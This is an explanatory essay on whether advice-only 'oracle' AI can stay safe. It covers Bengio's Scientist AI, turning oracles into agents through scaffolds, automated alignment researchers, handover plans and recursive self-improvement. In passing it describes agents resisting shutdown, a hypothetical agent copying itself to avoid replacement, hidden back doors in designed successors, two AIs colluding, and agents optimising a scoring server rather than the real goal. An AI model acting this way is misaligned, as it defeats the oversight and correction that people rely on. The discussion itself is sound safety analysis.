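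Other parts of the design guard against goals that might arise anyway. The system starts afresh with every question, so it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next. Users can ask what would happen if a computer deleted the answer before anyone read it, which avoids self-fulfilling predictions. The design also favors short theories, so ten extra bits of instructions for a hidden agenda would divide a theory's initial weight by 1,024. Any computing used for the agenda would also leave less for accurate prediction.

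Ordinary language models learn from text written by people, who have goals and sometimes lie. In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose to relabel such text before training. If an author writes that AI will never surpass humans, the data would record that this author made the claim on a certain date. The system would separately estimate whether the claim is true. A user could then ask the system what is true, whereas an ordinary language model might only imitate what somebody would write.

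The 2026 paper also proves that, under its assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and C is the most by which training could multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, and that C should be small because training never rewards consequences. But the theorem doesn't give a value for either number, and they have not yet specified a complete method for relabelling the data.

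Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards don't stop a user from supplying a goal through a scaffold. Even asking for a plan could bring back some of the danger, because a good plan for almost any goal may include gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. But if Scientist AI works as intended, an agent built on it will have a goal that a person wrote down.

### The decision to convert

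Self-interest might persuade some holders not to write down such a goal. Karnofsky told Tallinn that if he were greedy and had a superintelligent planner, he would use it to develop superweapons and take control of the world. He would not want to let the AI rewrite itself and act on its own, because he wouldn't trust any assurance that it would stay friendly. A holder would have less reason to hold back if the oracle could design an agent that the holder did trust. Holding back would also do little to protect everyone else, because the holder would have the superweapons either way.

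Readers of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reproduced his argument for discussion, disagreed about whether people could hold back from building agents for long. One compared expecting such restraint to expecting scientists to leave the atomic bomb alone once they knew it was possible. Another replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting fallout. That reader conceded, however, that such weapons need enormous infrastructure and political will, whereas an agent might need only information once computers are powerful enough.

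The extent of that concession depends on the method of conversion. One programmer can write a scaffold without telling anyone, whereas training a new agent or building a factory may take a large team. If each person working on a conversion has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that someone reports it is 5% for a lone programmer and about 87% for a team of 40. A holder who chose the team for its loyalty could make a report considerably less likely.

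Outsiders can also notice large projects. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that supercomputers are expensive, come from few producers and use a lot of electricity, so governments could track who has them. While a company orders chips, trains an agent and tests it, its engineers can refuse to continue and a regulator can ask what the agent is for. But if the company already ran a general agent, someone could change the agent's goal with a short edit, and it might act on the new goal before anyone else knew.

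The delay is most useful when somebody has the authority to stop the project. Karnofsky thought a planning superintelligence would be safe with a well-meaning user who was willing to accept checks and balances from others. For a user who wasn't, he recommended security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. A board, court or legislature could intervene between the request for a design and the agent's first action. If a ruler has already dismissed everyone who could intervene, the engineers may still refuse to build the agent, and other countries that find out about it may have time to prepare.

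## The view that an oracle should come first and an agent later

Some supporters of oracles see the holder's ability to ask for an agent as a reason to build the oracle. They expect people to want autonomous systems eventually, but doubt that anyone yet knows how to make one that is both superintelligent and safe. They would therefore start with an oracle, use it to learn how to build a safe agent, and then carry out a handover, a planned transfer of decisions from people advised by the oracle to the agent. The advice-only restriction would be temporary, keeping superintelligent agents out of the world until the research is done.

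### Asking an oracle for a safe agent

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave an early version of this view in 2012. They hoped that an oracle might find a design for a "friendly" AI, one whose goals are good for people, that was simple enough for people to check. Finding the design could take a superhuman search, but people might be able to confirm it themselves given enough time. The holder wouldn't have to trust the oracle completely, since a bad design would fail the check. However, there may be no design for a safe superintelligence that is simple enough for people to check.

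Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* proposed a more gradual process. If the first oracle isn't capable enough, people can ask it how to make a better one and carry out the changes themselves. They can also ask how to design a safe agent. Byrnes later added that even people who want a benevolent AI to run the world should support oracle research for this reason. One reader found it odd that an oracle could answer questions about technology that hasn't been invented yet and still be too weak for its holders' needs. This seems less odd if they need a safe agent, because an oracle might design excellent drugs and still not know how to give an agent goals that stay fixed as it learns.

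Bengio and colleagues propose a research programme in which scientists would use Scientist AI, their proposed predictor without goals, to investigate whether a superintelligent agent can be safe at all, or whether something fundamental rules this out, especially as computing power grows. The scientists would ask how to build such an agent only if they found that it can be safe. This order is sensible because a holder who asks only for the safest design may receive one that isn't safe enough. Bengio and colleagues also want to know whether assurances of safety can be firm or only probabilistic, and whether people can have strong assurances at every step.

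Scientist AI would propose experiments as well as arguments, choosing those that should most reduce the uncertainty between theories. If T is the theory and Y the result, the expected gain in information is

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − Σ P(T) × H(Y | T),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose one theory is that a safeguard works at any scale, another is that it weakens as computing grows, and the two are equally likely. Repeating a test at the present scale teaches nothing if both theories predict the same result. A test with ten times the computing is more useful if the first theory gives a 95% chance of passing and the second 20%. The expected gain is about 0.48 bits, nearly half of what it would take to settle the matter. A pass raises the first theory to 83%, and a failure lowers it to 6%.

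The main reason to put such questions to an oracle is trust. An agent with aims of its own could recommend code with a back door that people can't detect, and the supposedly safe successor would then serve the agent that designed it.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI companies have adopted much of this plan, but without the oracle. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years. Alignment here means getting AI systems to follow human intent. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to expand its work and align more capable systems step by step. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.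 OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 but kept the idea of automating alignment research.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), still proposes to build an automated AI researcher and work through the alignment problem with it. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company aims to have one by March 2028, and that it says its agents already do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

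Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, has continued this work at Anthropic. With Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, he gave AI agents an open research problem: how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. The weak model stands in for people supervising a superintelligence. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings and access to a server that scored results. The score was

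performance gap recovered = (s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the weak teacher's performance, c is the strong model's full capability and s is what the strong model achieves under the weak teacher.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days recovering 23% of the gap between the teacher's score and the score the strong model could reach. The agents reached 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' would be 79.4%. But the gains didn't carry over to a production model, so the agents had solved the problem the server scored and not the one Anthropic cared about. In a later project, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude trained models to do better on public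 benchmarks for alignment failures. Anthropic acknowledges there that the success of alignment research is extremely hard to measure.

All these automated researchers are agents that choose experiments and run code, so companies that rely on them give up the advantage Bengio and colleagues see in asking a system without goals. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay, points out that his proposal is circular, because he admits that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable and then proposes to solve the problem with another AI that people don't understand. The commentary acknowledges that scientists have often learned from instruments they didn't yet understand. Unlike a telescope, though, an agent may have an interest in what researchers conclude.

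Timing is another difficulty. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the same essay, notes that an AI able to automate alignment research looks much like one able to speed up AI development in general. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, thinks this acceleration could be extreme. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that within six months of full automation, AI research could make more algorithmic progress than in nearly a decade before it. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AIs to find the answer during the acceleration. With an oracle, people would have longer to consider each answer, provided nobody else was racing ahead.

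### From the first question to the handover

Suppose a government wants an agent to protect hospital computers from a hostile AI. An oracle-first plan might go through these steps:

| Step | Evidence needed before going on |
|---|---|
| Establish trust in the oracle | Accurate answers to questions people can check, and grounds in its training to expect honesty on the rest |
| Ask for a design | A well-supported answer that a safe agent is possible, with its assumptions listed |
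| Check the answer | Independent teams follow the argument and fail to break it |
| Build a small version | In a simulated hospital network, the agent behaves as the design predicts |
| Test it | Testers reliably find flaws that colleagues planted in other agents, and find none in this one |
| Extend its authority | A good record on decisions similar to those it will make next |
| Keep a way back | Staff can shut the agent down and run the network without it |

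To check the answer, people need to see how the oracle reached it. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to justify any step of an explanation in more detail on request, as scientists do when they review each other's work. The holder could also ask for a less capable agent if its design would be easier to follow. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting by turning a Scientist AI into an agent and surrounding it with guardrails. They think a guardrail alone may not give strong guarantees about an agent built by someone else, especially one that hides its goals.

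The Superalignment team planned to train misaligned models on purpose and test whether its methods could detect them. Suppose testers catch 18 of 20 such models, never raise a false alarm, and expect one design in ten to have a serious flaw. A design that passes then has about a 1.1% chance of being flawed. The calculation assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be false if an agent conceals its flaws.

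The hospital agent could begin by recommending which traffic to block, then block it for an hour at a time, and only later manage the whole network. Pachocki wants developers to build up safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) as their AIs become more capable. Auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce a minimum standard.

The hardest part may be keeping the ability to remove an agent once people have started using it. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, reports that MIRI, his institute, tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. An agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running. Even an agent that accepted shutdown would be hard to remove if the hospitals using it had dismissed everyone who knew how to work without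 it.

### Why hand over at all

Although an oracle can already provide science, designs and advice, Bengio and colleagues argue that people may also need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue system. Such a system could arise, for example, if hostile actors turned another non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, a risk they think regulations and treaties can reduce but not remove. So the ease of turning an oracle into an agent, which is supposed to show that restricting it to advice is useless, is also a reason for a careful holder to convert first. Pachocki likewise calls defence against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

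Much defensive work doesn't need an agent. For example, engineers can install an oracle's security patches months before an attack. An agent helps mainly when the defence has to respond faster than people can. Suppose the chance that a rogue system causes a catastrophe within ten years is 10% with oracle-designed defences and 4% with a defending agent as well. Handing defence over to the agent lowers the total risk only if the agent's own chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 6%. Even then, waiting can lower the risk further. If the extra exposure is spread evenly, a year without the agent adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk, so it is worth spending another year on testing if that cuts the agent's own risk from 5% to 3%.

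Christiano puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control much higher, at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He describes a danger that comes from rapidly automating AI research, which companies are doing partly in the name of defence, so his figures don't necessarily favour a quick handover. Huxiu makes a similar complaint about Pachocki's essay, that a company which says it must be fastest while everybody should slow down will never slow down itself.

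Some people would build an oracle and never move on to an agent. Byrnes asked why society shouldn't stop there, since oracles could automate the development of technology and help people think more clearly about their decisions. A reader replied that this arrangement couldn't last, because an unconstrained agent would essentially always surpass a person with an oracle, and that the only stable outcome was a single dominant power. If the reader is right, refusing a handover would only delay the agent, though the delay would still be useful if people spent it learning how to make the agent safe.

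One can also argue against handing control to an agent that works as intended. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warn that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). People could keep the formal right to overrule such an agent without knowing when to use it.

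OpenAI would let the limits loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need safeguards before each step up. This amounts to a slow handover that people could halt. By contrast, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they want governments to prevent it. They don't exempt a superintelligence that starts out as an oracle.

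### Whether people can check an answer that matters

In the same MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that human checking fails where an oracle-first plan most needs it, which is for "pivotal" acts large enough to prevent others from destroying the world with AI. If people can't already carry out such an act, the AI's plan for it must use facts they don't know, so they can't work out all its effects. An AI whose plans they could follow completely would be much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and safe to use after a human check. His argument would surely apply to the design of a superintelligent defender.

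He compares such a design to an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. People could study correct drawings of it without seeing why the air would come out cold, because they didn't know the physics. They could still build one and feel the air, which is why an oracle-first plan includes building and testing small versions. But people only test for effects they have thought of. Manufacturers began using CFC refrigerants around 1930, and chemists didn't work out until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

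Some answers are far easier to check than to find. A computer might need years to factor a large number, but it can quickly multiply the factors to confirm the result. Similarly, a short program could check a long proof that the hospital agent's software never exceeds its permissions. This supports Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's hope for a checkable design, at least for parts of an agent. The proof wouldn't show that the permissions are harmless, because that depends on how hospitals, patients and attackers behave.

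Yudkowsky's argument starts with what people don't know when they ask the oracle, but they could also learn from its explanation before they act. Suppose scientists would need thirty years to develop a theory of safe agents by themselves, but only three to study and test one that an oracle explained. They would understand the theory 27 years sooner. Rivals would have to hold back for those three years, and people would have to be able to learn the theory.

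A trustworthy oracle could also do much of the checking of a proposed agent. A large part of Yudkowsky's case concerns an AI that chooses its answers to deceive people. If the oracle is honest, people can ask it what a design would do that they might regret, including effects they would never have thought to test. They could put the same question to another oracle. Yudkowsky warns that two AIs might collude, with one hiding code in a design for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between them, but two predictors without goals would have no reason to do this.

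All of this depends on the first step, building an oracle that can be trusted. Yudkowsky argues that people can't establish an AI's honesty by watching its behaviour, because a sufficiently aware AI can choose what they see. Bengio and colleagues seek assurance from the training process instead, but their later theorem doesn't quantify how likely that process is to produce a dangerous predictor. Until someone can estimate that probability, a holder who can't check a design has no more reason to trust it than to trust the oracle that produced it.

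## What chat assistants that write agent software show

All three views assume that an oracle could supply a working design for an agent, at least if the agent is software. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence yet, but chat assistants offer a rough preview. They also answer questions in text, and since 2020 programmers have been building agents around models like them, sometimes with code that the model wrote.

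### From GPT-3 to BabyAGI

In June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave outside programmers access to its language models through a "text in, text out" interface. The best known of these models, GPT-3, had learned only to continue text, so it was about as passive as an AI can be. Within weeks, someone had connected it to a command line and was trying to make it run by itself.

*Building AGI Using Language Models*, an essay prompted by GPT-3, describes an agent made from a language model plus a goal and other parts that a programmer would have to add. The essay expresses more doubt about the model than about the added parts, because nobody knew whether larger versions would predict the real world well enough for the agent to work.

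OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023. According to *Auto-GPT*, an entry in the internet trends encyclopedia Know Your Meme, Toran Bruce Richards released the first version of the agent program Auto-GPT two days later. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, dates the upload to 30 March, but even by that date, the first popular scaffold for GPT-4 appeared only 16 days after the model. Auto-GPT takes a goal from the user, has GPT-4 write its own follow-up prompts, and stores earlier results in a database as its memory.

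BabyAGI followed within weeks. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. His program repeats three prompts:

1. Carry out the first task on the list.
2. Read the result and add any new tasks that it suggests.
3. Put the list in order of importance for the overall goal.

If the goal is to sell scheduling software to hospitals, the first task might be to list hospitals that have complained about their current system. That list leads to a new task for each hospital, and the third prompt puts the most likely buyers first.

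GPT-4 apparently wrote Nakajima's program, BabyAGI. The VibecodedThis article *BabyAGI* reports that he spent about three hours on it over two days and used roughly 50 prompts. The account is unsigned and secondhand, so the figures are rough, but they are plausible for a program short enough to read in one sitting. Nakajima supplied the idea, but he told Kahn that he was mainly an investor and not a software developer, which suggests that GPT-4 supplied most of the programming skill.

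Auto-GPT is weaker evidence of what a model's answers can supply, because Richards, who wrote it, was a game developer with decent programming experience and could have written it without much help. *On AutoGPT*, a post on LessWrong, credited it to a venture capitalist who didn't code, but a reader pointed out that the post had confused it with the venture capitalist's own program.

The original BabyAGI also lacked an important part of an agent. The planner Nakajima made in three hours could direct itself, but Kahn reports that it didn't execute its responses. If the next task was to email a hospital, GPT-4 wrote the email and the program went on to the next task without sending it. Other developers, including a team at the software company LangChain, soon made versions that acted on the internet.

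These early agents often failed at long tasks, largely because mistakes accumulated. If a model takes the right step 95% of the time and never recovers from a wrong one, it finishes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it finishes about 78% of the time. A scaffold can help by checking each step and retrying failed ones, but the quickest way to improve an agent like BabyAGI was to wait for a better model. Developers could build something that looked like an agent in days, but they had to wait much longer for models that could make it reliable.

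### A model that designs agents

Nakajima told GPT-4 what kind of program he wanted. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune had GPT-4 invent the designs too. They describe the task as a search with three parts: a space of possible agents, a method of exploring it, and a test that scores each candidate. Earlier searches had mostly varied the wording of prompts, but Hu and colleagues let the model write the agent as a computer program, which can in principle express any design.

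Their method, Meta Agent Search, gives GPT-4 a framework of under 100 lines with basic functions, such as one for sending a question to a language model. It then goes through these steps:

1. Start an archive with well-known designs by people, such as one that has several copies of a model debate the answer.
2. Show GPT-4 the archive and ask for an interesting new design, first as a description and then as code.
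3. Have GPT-4 review its design twice to check that it is new.
4. Run the design on practice questions. If the code fails, return the error to GPT-4 for repair, up to five times.
5. Add the design and its score to the archive, and return to step 2.

Hu and colleagues ran their search for 25 rounds on small puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver works out the rule that turns one grid of colours into another. They ran it for 30 rounds on each of four other tests. To save money, they ran the finished designs on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one that designed them. The table compares the best human design with the best design from the search.

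| Test | Best design by people | Best design by GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 13.6 |
| Mathematics in several languages (% correct) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 14.4 |
| Questions from many subjects (% correct) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 3.7 |
| Graduate-level science (% correct) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 3.0 |
| ARC puzzles (% correct) | 8.0 | 13.7 | 5.7 |

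The gains in reading and mathematics are large. The science gain is within the margin of error, and the ARC figure is somewhat inflated because Hu and colleagues chose the winning designs by their scores on the test questions. They attribute the smaller science gain to frequent gaps in GPT-3.5's knowledge, which no arrangement of prompts could fill. In their view, the model had enough knowledge for the reading and mathematics questions but made mistakes that a good design can catch.

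The designs also worked on tests they weren't made for. Designs found in the mathematics search beat the best human design by 25.9 percentage points on a separate set of school problems, and also did better on reading comprehension. Rewriting only the prompts raised the mathematics score to just 30.6%, so the structure of the program seems to matter.

On ARC, the winning design asks GPT-3.5 for several solutions, collects criticism from simulated experts, refines the solutions and combines the best. GPT-4 introduced parts of this design in rounds 3, 5, 11 and 12, and Hu and colleagues say the archive let GPT-4 build on earlier ideas.

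El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested that explanation in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* and found that showing the model the full archive of earlier designs made its new designs worse. On four of the same tests, the best human designs averaged 49.0. Searches averaged 52.2 when the model saw every earlier design, 55.2 when it saw the seven best so far, and 55.9 when it saw only the seven original human designs. So the model could improve on human designs, but most of the improvement came from making many attempts and keeping the best.

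El and colleagues also asked when the search pays for itself. Let F be the cost of the search, c and p the cost per question and success rate of a human design, and c′ and p′ the same for the new one. The new design gives cheaper correct answers once the number of questions exceeds

n = F / (p′c/p − c′),

provided the bottom line is positive. Suppose a search costs $10 and raises the success rate from 60% to 70%, while the cost per question rises from 1 cent to 1.1 cents. It pays for itself after 15,000 questions. If the cost per question rises to 1.2 cents, it never does. El and colleagues found a break-even point of about 15,000 questions on two tests and none on the other two. This would matter to a company with a large volume of routine questions, but hardly to a state that wants an agent for one important job.

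A bigger difficulty in applying either result to oracles is that Hu and colleagues use "agent" to mean a program that answers a single question by querying a model several times. These programs don't send or buy anything, or cope with a world that changes in response, and Hu and colleagues list such tasks as future work. GPT-4 had designed better ways of answering questions, which is closer to improving an oracle than to replacing one with an agent.

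The procedure would suit an oracle's holder fairly well. Each design needs at most eight answers from GPT-4 if one answer contains both the description and the code: one for the design, two for the reviews and five for repairs. Thirty designs would take up to 240 answers, which a person could copy by hand in about 14 hours at Nakajima's pace. Testing is harder to do by hand. The ARC search tried 25 designs five times each on 20 practice questions, or 2,500 attempts. Even at one query per attempt, copying would take about 150 hours at the same pace. For testing, the holder would need automated access to a model, though not necessarily to the oracle.

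### Stronger models and larger projects

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) turned 1,000 AI research papers, on subjects from network architecture to agents, into tasks in which a model tries to beat the published method. In one version the model starts with that method, and in the other it gets only the problem. Leading models beat the published method 74% of the time.

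In one experiment, Lu and colleagues trained a small model to propose research ideas, while a stronger model, which they kept unchanged, wrote the code and ran the experiments. This separates ideas from execution, much as an oracle does. With the stronger model's help, the small model's ideas matched those of leading models on the typical unseen task. A text proposal can therefore contain much of the value of a research project, at least if the recipient is highly capable. An oracle's holder with a good engineering team could have the team do the stronger model's work, at human speed.

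The tasks are small, however. Lu and colleagues chose papers that take few resources to reproduce, and the task rules often fix the model size, data and computing power so that only a better method can win. Success on these tasks shows that models can improve parts of a training recipe, but it is weaker evidence that a model could write the whole recipe for a capable agent, because some problems appear only at full scale.

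AI companies use their own agents in full-scale work. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent it released in February 2026, as its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Two OpenAI researchers also said in 2025 that they had used an agent to train its successor. Together, these statements are good evidence that AI contributes to real agent products. But "instrumental" could cover anything from fixing bugs to choosing the training method, and the company already had the chips, data and engineers. An agent that can run its own code and read the errors also has an easier job than an oracle that relies on someone to report them.

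Smaller projects have had more mixed results. Nakajima later rewrote BabyAGI so that it could write new functions when a user asked for something it couldn't do. According to VibecodedThis, the code BabyAGI produces often needs cleaning up by hand.

### How much the scaffold adds

Hu and colleagues also ran their ARC designs on other models, which lets us compare the effects of a better scaffold and a better model. The last row below shows one design from GPT-4's search. Claude Sonnet was the strongest Anthropic model they tested.

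| Scaffold | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to reason step by step | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| The best scaffold designed by people | 8.0% | 39.3% |
| A scaffold designed by GPT-4 | 12.7% | 48.3% |

GPT-4's scaffold scores roughly twice as high as the simple prompt on either model. Switching from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet roughly quadruples the score, whether the agent uses the simple prompt or GPT-4's scaffold. These ratios are approximate because the test had only 60 questions, and the nine-point lead over the best human-designed scaffold on Claude Sonnet amounts to five or six puzzles. But most of the strongest agent's ability clearly came from Claude Sonnet, which GPT-4 hadn't designed.

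Better models also seem to need less elaborate scaffolds. GPT-3.5 did best with a complicated system of feedback, probably because it was bad at judging its own answers. The stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. If this continues, an oracle's scaffold design will become less valuable, since a simple one that anybody can download will do nearly as well.

The model and scaffold are harder to separate when predicting how an agent will behave. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) treat the agent as the two together. They criticise safety tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Anyone who expects an agent built on that model to act as the model answered must assume that four differences between them don't matter: what they receive as input, what they can do,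 how they interact with their surroundings, and how they process information.

In one of their examples, a developer is about to replace a model. A questionnaire explains this to the model, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent in the same position might only receive messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and tomorrow's software update. It would have to work out for itself that the update will replace it and that it could prevent this, so the model's answer to the questionnaire may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

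Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open. They are writing about how models tend to behave, but their reasoning seems to apply to ability as well, because a model that picks the right action from a short list may miss the relevant email among 500 others. An oracle's record of good answers is therefore limited evidence that it would be a good or safe agent inside a loop. The holder can learn more by running the loop in a simulated office or hospital that includes the same irrelevant material as a real one.

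### What an oracle's holder might still lack

Today's agent designs mostly wrap a model already trained to act. Its developers had it practise using tools, writing and running code, and recovering from errors, and rewarded it for finishing tasks. A short scaffold works well around such a model because the difficult part, training it to act, is already done. How much this helps an oracle's holder depends on which models they can query automatically.

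If the holder can send the oracle automated questions, a scaffold may be enough to turn it into an agent, and the holder can download one without asking the oracle for anything. An oracle with no practice at acting might not do well in a loop. GPT-4 had trouble in 2023 even though it had learned from a vast amount of text by people who make plans and pursue goals. A superintelligent oracle might not need the practice, since "which command should the program run next?" is a question about the world like any other.

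A holder who has to type each question to the oracle by hand needs another model to run the agent. In 2023, the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that free models as capable as GPT-4 might one day power such agents, and several free models are now that capable. The oracle could design an excellent scaffold for one of them. The ARC results suggest that the agent would be noticeably better than others built on the same model but far less intelligent than the oracle, because a scaffold passes on little of its designer's ability.

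To get an agent as capable as the oracle, this holder would have to train a new model. The oracle can't just write one out. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and printing it at 1,000 one-byte characters a second would take more than six years. The oracle would also have to work out the parameters first, which is what training does. So the answer has to be a training recipe, and the holder must find the computing power to carry it out.

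BabyAGI and Meta Agent Search provide no evidence about that route, because both started with finished models. The 2026 research tasks provide a little. An oracle might find a method that needs far less computing power than present ones, but we can't infer this from how easily GPT-4 wrote a to-do list program.

### A more direct experiment

Researchers could test the premise more directly by giving a person a text-only model and measuring how long the two take to produce a working agent. The model should not have been trained to use tools, which rules out most current chat assistants. Ideally, its training text would all date from before 2020. A newer model's training data probably includes the code for BabyAGI and dozens of later scaffolds, so the model could reproduce a known design without being able to invent one.

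The person would paste the model's code into a computer, run it, and report the output word for word. They could rent computers or install software on the model's instructions, within a fixed budget, but they couldn't correct a mistake or choose between two suggestions. People without programming experience would be best, since an engineer might fix a missing bracket without noticing. The researchers would log every exchange.

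They would also have to define a working agent in advance. One reasonable standard is that it completes, without help, half of a set of unfamiliar computer tasks that each take a skilled person an hour. The original BabyAGI would fail because it couldn't carry out its own instructions.

The experiment should have three versions. In the first, the finished agent may query the text-only model automatically. In the second, it may use only a weaker model that anyone can download. In the third, it can't use any existing model, so the copyist has to train one by following the text-only model's instructions. For comparison, other copyists would work from public manuals and code without a model to ask, and experienced engineers would attempt the same job. If the copyists with manuals finished just as quickly, the model's answers would have added little.

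The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how long this might take. When Lu and colleagues had AI agents turn research papers into tasks, which includes reproducing each paper's main result, the typical paper took 730 turns. At 3.6 minutes per turn, a copyist would need about 44 hours, a little over a working week. Training would add to this, and in the third version it might take up most of the total time.

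Suppose the first version takes an afternoon, the second takes a week and produces a mediocre agent, and the third fails within the budget. The advice-only restriction would then depend heavily on stopping automated questions. If the third version also succeeded within weeks, controls on access would gain the holder's opponents very little time. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a stronger model might succeed where this one didn't. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with increasingly capable models and see how quickly the time needed falls.

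## Whether oracles could design better successors while people do the building

As Byrnes suggested, someone who has an oracle can ask it how to make a better one. If people build that successor and ask it the same question, each generation helps to produce the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though they usually mean an AI that does all the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and says that nobody has achieved this yet. An oracle that only answers questions can't meet that definition, because people have to install the code, start the training and report the results. How much they slow the process depends on how much of the work is design.

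### The improvement cycle

One generation takes five steps:

1. The holder asks the oracle for a better design.
2. Engineers implement it: they write or install the code, prepare the data and set up the computers.
3. They train the successor.
4. They test what it can do and whether they can trust it.
5. They put the next request for a design to the successor.

Asking takes no time worth counting, so

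cycle time = design + implementation + training + testing.

Suppose a company spends 5 months on design, 2 on implementation, 3 on training and 2 on testing, which makes 12. An oracle that designs instantly cuts the cycle to 7 months, a speed-up of 12/7, or about 1.7. A cleverer oracle can't improve on that by designing faster. The other stages have to shrink too:

| Change, added to those above it | Design | Implementation | Training | Testing | Total (months) | Speed-up |
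|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| The oracle designs instantly | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Implementation takes a week | 0 | 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 5.25 | 2.3 |
| Training takes three weeks | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Testing takes a week | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 9.6 |

Even a speed-up of 1.7 may be too high an estimate, because AI researchers spend much of the design stage running small experiments, and an oracle can't run any. If it needs ten rounds of results before it settles on a design, and engineers take four days to run each round, design still takes about 1.3 months and the speed-up falls to 1.4.

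However, the calculation assumes that the oracle's designs are no better than the ones people would have found. Having people do the building limits how often the AI improves, but not how much it improves each time. If each generation is twice as capable as the last by some measure, a 12-month cycle gives a 32-fold improvement in five years and a 7-month cycle gives about 380-fold. If the oracle's designs quadruple the measure each time, the 7-month cycle gives about 145,000-fold.

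Progress becomes explosive when its growth rate keeps rising. If the cycle stays at 7 months, each generation has to bring a larger gain than the last. Otherwise the remaining stages have to keep getting shorter, not just once. Implementation is the easiest to shorten, since an oracle can supply finished code and instructions for the engineers. Training time depends on computing power. A design that needs half the computing can train in half the time, but only if the company doesn't use the saving to train a larger model.

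### Returns to research effort

Whether the gains from each generation grow or shrink depends on how quickly research gets harder. Economists describe the returns to research effort with a number, r, which is how many times AI efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. Efficiency here means how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power. If doubling the research makes AI four times as efficient, r is 2, and if it makes AI about 1.4 times as efficient, r is 0.5.

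Now suppose AI does all the research and its computing power is fixed. Doubling its efficiency then doubles the rate at which it does research. But each further doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1, the extra work and the extra speed cancel, and doublings come at a steady pace. Above 1 they come faster and faster, and below 1 they slow down. If the first doubling takes six months, ten of them, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would go like this:

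| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |
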